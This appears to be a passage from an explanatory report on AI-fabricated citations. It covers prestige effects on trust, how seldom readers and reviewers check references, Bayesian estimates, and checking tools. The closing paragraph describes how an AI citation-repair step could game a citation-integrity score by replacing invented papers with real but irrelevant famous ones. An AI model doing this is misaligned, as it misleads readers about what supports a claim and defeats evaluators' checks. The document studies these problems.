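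A label on a short text can also change how much readers trust it, without adding any evidence. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants rated comments, some of which had a label stating whether a human, an AI or both had written them. Among the 415 people who correctly identified their label, trust averaged 3.69 for comments labelled as human, 2.88 for those labelled as AI and 2.71 for those with no label. However, these labels described who wrote the comment rather than a source it cited.

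Interviews suggest that researchers use prestige mainly to decide what to read. Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025), in *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, spoke to eight researchers who use AI for their writing. The researchers didn't trust its references and looked them up by hand, but they said that a well-known author or prestigious venue gave them "a much better sense of relevance". If researchers use prestige this way, a famous name could make them more likely to look for a fabricated paper and discover that it doesn't exist.

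Li and Aral's design could measure the effect of prestige with few changes. A researcher could keep the answer and the number of links the same, and replace only a well-known journal with an obscure one. Li and Aral's comparison of valid and invalid links was more precise than their comparison of answers with and without links, because each person rated both valid and invalid links. A prestige comparison made the same way, with the same number of people, would probably detect a difference of about 0.04 points, less than half the effect of having links at all.

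### How rarely people look

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who use a chatbot at least once a month, and 94.7% said they verified some of its responses. Only 14 people said they always did. Looking at the sources the chatbot provided was one of the most common methods.

Readers who say they "sometimes" check sources seldom do, their behaviour suggests. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. People check more often in experiments, where they know someone is studying them, but still not much. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) tested four ways of displaying sources on 394 people. The more visible displays led people to move the mouse over sources much more often, but clicks were infrequent with all four.

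Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even with that instruction, the students seldom used the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with students hovering over about 22% of them and clicking on about 12%.

The researchers also graded the chatbots' references on four-point scales. Of the nine chatbots, Qwen, a Chinese model, had the second-highest score for the authority of its sources (3.22) but the lowest for accuracy (2.27). References that didn't exist got the minimum mark for accuracy but could still score well for authority. The students often accepted Qwen's answers without opening its references, so many would not have noticed the problem. The study had only 12 students and one main grader, so it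 is weak evidence that respectable sources can hide poor references.

Researchers often skip the check as well. In a survey of researchers by Xu and colleagues, with 94 valid responses, 41.5% of authors admitted to copying entries in BibTeX, a standard reference format, without checking them. Many such entries come ready-made from publishers and are mostly correct. Copying without checking could let an invented entry through, but the figure doesn't measure how many authors have let that happen. Among reviewers, 76.7% said they don't check references thoroughly, and 74.5% of all respondents considered peer review ineffective at catching citation errors.

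Checking references thoroughly would take a lot of work. When Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 references in conference papers, a team of 16 needed about a month to go through them. Papers at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, cited about 15 works on average in the 1980s and more than 80 in 2024 (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*).

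Reviewers get little guidance on which citations to check. Fang and colleagues read the reviewer guidelines of six major conferences. Only ICLR instructed reviewers to look up citations, and none of the conferences explained how to judge whether a citation supports the claim it follows. The 12 reviewers they interviewed treated checking as a low priority and differed in which citations they checked. In their survey of 203 researchers with reviewing experience, checking habits were related to how trustworthy citations seemed. A famous journal's name could make reviewers less likely to check an invented reference by making it look trustworthy, but this correlation isn't enough to establish that it does.

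### What gets past moderators and reviewers

Most fabricated references pass both preprint moderation and peer review. Zhao and colleagues compared 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected with those they had accepted. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators don't check reference lists systematically, so they probably rejected most of these manuscripts for other faults. An estimated 78.8% of the fabricated references still passed moderation.

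To see how many fabricated references journals catch, Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions. They estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published papers.

A little random checking would produce about the same figure. If three reviewers each looked up one reference in 20, chosen at random, the probability that all three would miss a given fabricated reference is 0.95³, or about 86%. Many other combinations of checking habits would give the same result, and authors may have removed some of the references themselves. But in this example, reviewers do some checking and still miss most fabrications.

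However, reviewers don't choose at random which references to check. If familiar names make them less careful, as Ansari suggests, fabrications with famous names will get through review more often than others. If they look up the references that seem important, those fabrications could be caught more often. In Zhao and colleagues' data, about 15% of the fabricated references disappeared between preprint and publication. Comparing the journals and authors named in those references with the ones named in the references that remained could show which is true.

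In PubMed Central, fabricated references were markedly less common in papers published in the tenth of journals with the highest impact, and markedly more common in the lowest tenth. Among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no steady trend. Leading journals may check references more carefully, but their authors may also rely less on AI to produce them.

Readers expect a respectable journal to have checked its references. Retraction Watch reports that a psychologist at a hospital in Sheffield asked the librarian, Jessica Waite, for two articles cited in a paper in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, a Springer Nature journal. Waite looked up the journal issues in which the articles should have appeared and found different articles. She then searched for the other references, and 12 of the 14 did not exist. Waite said she expected this on the wider internet, "but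 not in reputable scientific journals".

The author said she had submitted the wrong draft. She sent Retraction Watch a replacement list of 21 sources, only four of which it could verify, and then a third list of 25, all of which appeared to be real. She had replaced nearly the whole list, yet she said the paper's claims had not changed. Readers would normally assume that a paper's claims rest on the works it cites.

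### What it costs the sources named

An invented reference can damage the reputation of the source it names. Research the BBC published in October 2025 found that people who see errors in AI news summaries blame the news provider as well as the AI developer. A broadcaster can therefore lose trust over a report it never made. The risk is probably greatest for well-known outlets, because readers are more likely to remember that a false story was attributed to the BBC than to an unfamiliar site.

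Fabricated references can benefit some researchers and harm others. Guillaume Cabanac found a citation crediting him with a *Nature* article he never published. Xu and colleagues warn that invented references could distort measures such as the h-index, which ranks researchers by how often others cite their papers. Zhao and colleagues found that the traceable authors in fabricated references had already published more than most, so any benefit would go largely to people who need it least. Other researchers lose citations that a more careful writer would have given to their real papers.

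A researcher named in a fabricated reference may have to answer for a claim they never made. Someone who reads that a named expert found a drug to be safe may repeat the claim under that expert's name, and few will look for the paper first. The *Guardian* could tell its readers that a story was false, but a researcher has no comparable way to reach the people who read the reference, and may not learn that it exists unless an editor or reader asks for a copy of the paper.

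## How much a prestigious name tells a reader about whether a reference is real

A journal's name helps a reader judge a reference only if fabricated and real references name that journal at different rates. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much it helps. If F means that a reference is fabricated, R that it is real and T that it names a top journal, then

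P(F | T) = P(T | F) P(F) / [P(T | F) P(F) + P(T | R) P(R)]

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 references, 200 of them fabricated, and 40% of the fabricated ones and 25% of the real ones name a top journal. Then 80 fabricated references and 200 real ones name a top journal. Seeing a top journal's name should therefore raise a reader's estimate of the chance that a reference is fabricated from 20% to 80/280, or about 29%, while seeing a lesser journal's name should lower it to about 17%.

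If 25% of both real and fabricated references named a top journal, the chance that a reference was fabricated would stay at 20% whatever the journal. If only 10% of fabricated references did, and the share for real ones stayed at 25%, the chance would fall to about 9% for a reference that named a top journal. Nobody has published the actual share for fabricated references, so a reader can't know whether a top journal should raise suspicion or lower it.

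Walters and Wilder found that 98% of fabricated articles named a journal that exists, as practically all real references do. Knowing that the journal exists lowers the chance of fabrication only from 20% to 19.7%. Zhao and colleagues found that authors named in fabricated references were 22.2% less likely to match a researcher working on the subject, so a match lowers the chance from 20% to about 16%. They also found that the matched authors are unusually prolific, but this is harder to use because they report an average difference and not the share of authors above some level of fame.

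Where a reference comes from tells a reader more about whether it is real than the prestige of the journal it names. Zhao and colleagues estimate that in August 2025, 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, were fabricated, as were 1.91% of those on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science and law. Even with the hypothetical shares of 40% and 25%, seeing a top journal's name would raise the chance that a reference is fabricated to only 0.34% on bioRxiv and 3.0% on SSRN. Fabrication is far more common when a model answers from memory. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, the rate was 35.3% for models released in 2026, and a top journal's name would raise the chance to about 47%.

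### Famous works and famous journals

A reference to a very famous paper deserves more trust than a reference to an unfamiliar paper in a famous journal. Models can often recall the most highly cited papers almost word for word, so a reference to U-Net, a standard method for analysing medical images, very probably points to a real paper, even if some details are wrong. The journal's name is weaker evidence, because most papers in *Nature* are much less famous than U-Net and a model can attach the name to any title.

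For an expert, an unfamiliar title in a famous journal can even be a warning. Suppose a specialist recognises 80% of the real papers on her subject in top journals, 30% of those in other journals, and none of the fabricated ones. Suppose also that, of the same 1,000 references, 25% of the real ones and 25% of the fabricated ones name a top journal, so there is no prestige skew. Among the references to top journals, 50 of the titles she doesn't recognise are fabricated and 40 are real, so an unfamiliar title has a 56% chance of being fabricated. Among the others, 150 of the unfamiliar titles are fabricated and 420 are real, so the chance is 26%. For a newcomer who recognises none of the papers, the chance is 20% in both cases.

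Recognition can also mislead. Someone who knows Self-Refine might accept the altered version İlter found, which adds "with GPT-4" to the title, because most of it looks right.

### Agreement between models and repetition

Agreement between models is better evidence that a reference is real than a famous name is, because different models seldom invent the same reference. Naser tested ten models and found that titles given by only one of them matched a real paper 16.5% of the time. The rate was 87.4% for titles given by two models, 91.8% for three, 92.1% for four and 97% for five or more.

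Naser also gives a rate of 95.6% for titles named by three *or more* models. This rate is the better guide for a reader who gets the same title from all three models they ask, since other models might have named it too. It may still be too high, because if the count includes the prompts that listed real papers to choose from, models will often have agreed simply because they saw the same list.

Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when the models are related. Naser measured the overlap between two models as the number of titles they shared divided by the number of distinct titles from either. It was 0.54 for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, but between 0.15 and 0.25 for most pairs. Even unrelated models could repeat a mistake that is common in their training text. The wrong title for AugMix that Xu and colleagues found in 16 papers has 220 citations in Google Scholar, so several models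 may well have learned it.

Asking one model the same question several times works for much the same reason. A reference that recurred in Naser's repeated runs was about three times as likely to match a real paper as one that appeared once. But both methods favour famous works, so a real but obscure paper that only one model produces, and only sometimes, will look fabricated.

### What the text of a reference gives away

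Naser also trained a classifier to identify hallucinated references from their text alone, using 27 features, including title length, number of authors and year. Its AUC was 0.876, which means it would rate a random hallucinated reference as more suspicious than a random real one 87.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On references from models excluded from its training data, its average AUC fell to 0.834, ranging from 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.672 for Kimi K2.5.

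No single feature came close to that performance. The best, publication year, had an AUC of 0.619. Hallucinated references were on average 10.5 years old and real ones 11.7, a difference too small to help much in judging any one reference. A very recent date is a stronger warning if the model hasn't searched, since the paper may be newer than the model's training text.

The abbreviation "et al." appeared in 22% of the real references but only 5% of those labelled hallucinated. Most of the references labelled hallucinated were probably real papers with imperfect details, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise careless references. It counted the words and letters in a journal's name and flagged generic names, but it had no measure of prestige, such as impact factor. Adding impact factors would show whether prestige improves the prediction.

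### Checks that a fabricated reference can pass

A working link doesn't show that a reference is real, because it may lead to a different paper. Ansari counted 33 invented NeurIPS citations with an identifier belonging to another paper. This was the main fault in four of them, and the other 29 also had a more obvious one. In the biomedical test, one model gave the exact title of a heart study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

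Two of İlter's nine chimeric references carried the correct preprint number of the work they distorted, so following the link would seem to confirm them. Title searches weren't reliable either. İlter's first automated pass put only five of the 13 fabricated references in the categories for suspected fabrications, because the other eight had titles close to those of real works. A later comparison of authors flagged two of the nine chimeric references. İlter found the rest by reading the entries, one of which credits a paper to "The AI Guy".

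A Google Scholar entry doesn't prove that a work exists either, because the entry may be based only on other papers' bibliographies. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have become much more common since 2024 among references they couldn't match to a real publication. The untraceable reference to *Computer Applications in Engineering Education* that Xu and colleagues found has one of these entries. Several papers cite the work, but the researchers could find no copy of it.

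Even finding the full text of a cited work may not show that the reference is real. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) checked papers from four computing conferences. One cited work didn't exist at the place given, but they found its exact title on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can upload a paper. The document had bulleted lists instead of paragraphs and empty figures. Somebody had uploaded it on the day submissions to the conference closed.

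### Using models as checkers

Some models do worse than chance when asked whether a reference is real. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 50 valid references and 50 invalid ones, one at a time, with web search requested. On average, the models judged 38% correctly. GPT-5 scored 36% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 27%. The best, ERNIE 4.5, reached 56% by calling 94 of the 100 references invalid.

Random guessing would score about 50%, so a lack of knowledge alone can't explain these results. The researchers may have counted unusable answers as wrong, or the valid references may have been unusually hard. The references came from their check of conference papers, in which many valid entries had failed the automatic search. The search tools may also not have been working, as in the researchers' main test.

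Newer systems do far better, particularly when software finds a record first and the model only has to compare it with the reference. In *CiteCheck*, Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) built such a system and tested it on physics references that were correct, slightly altered or entirely fabricated. It sorted 88.9% of them correctly. When GPT, Claude and Gemini models were asked directly, sometimes with web search, the best result was 83.2%. GPT-4o-mini produced the false references, which may have been easier to spot than those that get past authors and reviewers.

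Detection tools have had mixed results on references from real manuscripts. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) describes a system of several cooperating models that identified 97.1% of known fabricated references in real submissions. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that GPTZero's tool flagged only 338 of 467 faulty references from real manuscripts, or 72%. Ansari's 100 citations also came from GPTZero's tool, so that collection may be missing many fabrications.

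Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports on another checker, which Shin and colleagues tested on 270 references in cardiology. It caught 60 of the 62 faulty ones and wrongly flagged about three of the other 208. Passing this check is much stronger evidence than any name:

| What the reader learns | Share of fabricated or faulty references | Share of real or sound references | Chance of fabrication or fault, starting from 20% |
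|---|---|---|---|
| It names a top journal (invented shares) | 40% | 25% | 29% |
| Its journal exists (Walters and Wilder) | 98% | about 100% | about 20% |
| Its author list includes "et al." (Naser) | 5% | 22% | 5% |
| It passes the cardiology checker (Yesil Science) | 3% | 99% | under 1% |

Failing the check is less conclusive where fabrication is rare. In PubMed Central, about 27 of every 10,000 references were fabricated in August 2025. A checker this accurate would catch 26 of them but also flag about 140 real references, so only about one in six flagged references would be fabricated.

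### A check that is enough

Every part of a reference has to match the same record. Shi and colleagues write this as a product,

S = t × a × u × v × y

in which the letters stand for the title, authors, web address or identifier, venue and year. Each is 1 if it agrees with the record and 0 if it doesn't, so a single mismatch makes S zero. They allow for ordinary differences, such as a paper that appeared as a preprint one year and in a journal the next. The Shetty entry, the invented paper on fertility preservation, would fail on its DOI alone.

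The record should come from the publisher or an index such as PubMed, not from another paper's bibliography. If a search finds nothing, the reader can open the cited volume at the cited pages, as Bienz and colleagues did. An unrelated article on those pages shows that the reference is wrong as written.

An inconclusive automated check doesn't show that a work is invented. Of the 326 references that İlter's automated checks couldn't settle, only 13 were fabricated. Another 189 were real works that İlter found as cited or under a later title, and 19 were real but missing from the indexes.

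A reference that passes all these checks still has to support the claim it follows, and a reader can confirm that only by reading the work. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes an answer on the safety of mRNA vaccines that reported an efficacy of about 91% and gave a valid PubMed number, but the number belonged to an eye study with no mention of vaccines. The efficacy figure was roughly right, and the model had named the correct trial in its text, but anyone following the reference would have found no evidence for the figure.

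### What retrieval changes

Web search makes wholly invented papers much rarer. Shin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 cardiology reviews with web search, then checked all 8,050 references. According to Yesil Science, 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references had problems, as did 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's. Only 0.6% of the faults were pure fabrications, or fewer than two in every 1,000 references. Without search, Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated 21.3% of its references in the biomedical test, though the task was different.

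When only two in 1,000 references are fabricated, a reader learns almost nothing from a prestigious name about whether a reference is real. Even with the hypothetical skew toward prestigious sources, such a name would raise the chance of fabrication only from 0.2% to about 0.3%. Of the remaining faults, 77% were valid PubMed numbers that led to a different article, which a reader who checks only that the link works would miss.

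Jeong found a similar pattern in three models that could search ten biomedical databases. Only 0.7% of their 4,863 identifiers were fabricated, but a judge model classified 15.9% of the real ones as leading to papers that didn't support the claim. A second judge classified 10.6% that way. For comparison, Baethge and Jergas estimated the rate of serious quotation errors in medical papers at 8.0%, though they defined errors slightly differently.

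Prestige gives no protection against this fault, since a model can also cite a genuine *Lancet* paper for something the paper never says.

Access to search also doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. On one set of harder questions, two of Jeong's three models skipped search more than 60% of the time. Models that do search can still make up web addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that between 3% and 13% of the addresses cited by ten models, most from 2025 or earlier, had probably never existed. The rate was 10.7% for research agents and 4.8% for models with ordinary search. When the researchers gave three models a tool to test links, the share of dead links in their answers fell below 1%.

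Automatic repair can remove fabrications without making the references any more useful. Sciety's *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* describes a comparison of six AI systems that write medical research papers. Between 2.9% and 36.8% of their references were hallucinated. Adding a step that verified and replaced references raised the best system's score for citation integrity from 40.0 to 90.9. But a reviewer on PREreview, a preprint review site, objected that the comparison checked only whether the replacements existed, not whether they were relevant. A system could earn the same score by replacing every invented paper with a real one from a famous journal, even if none supported the text.
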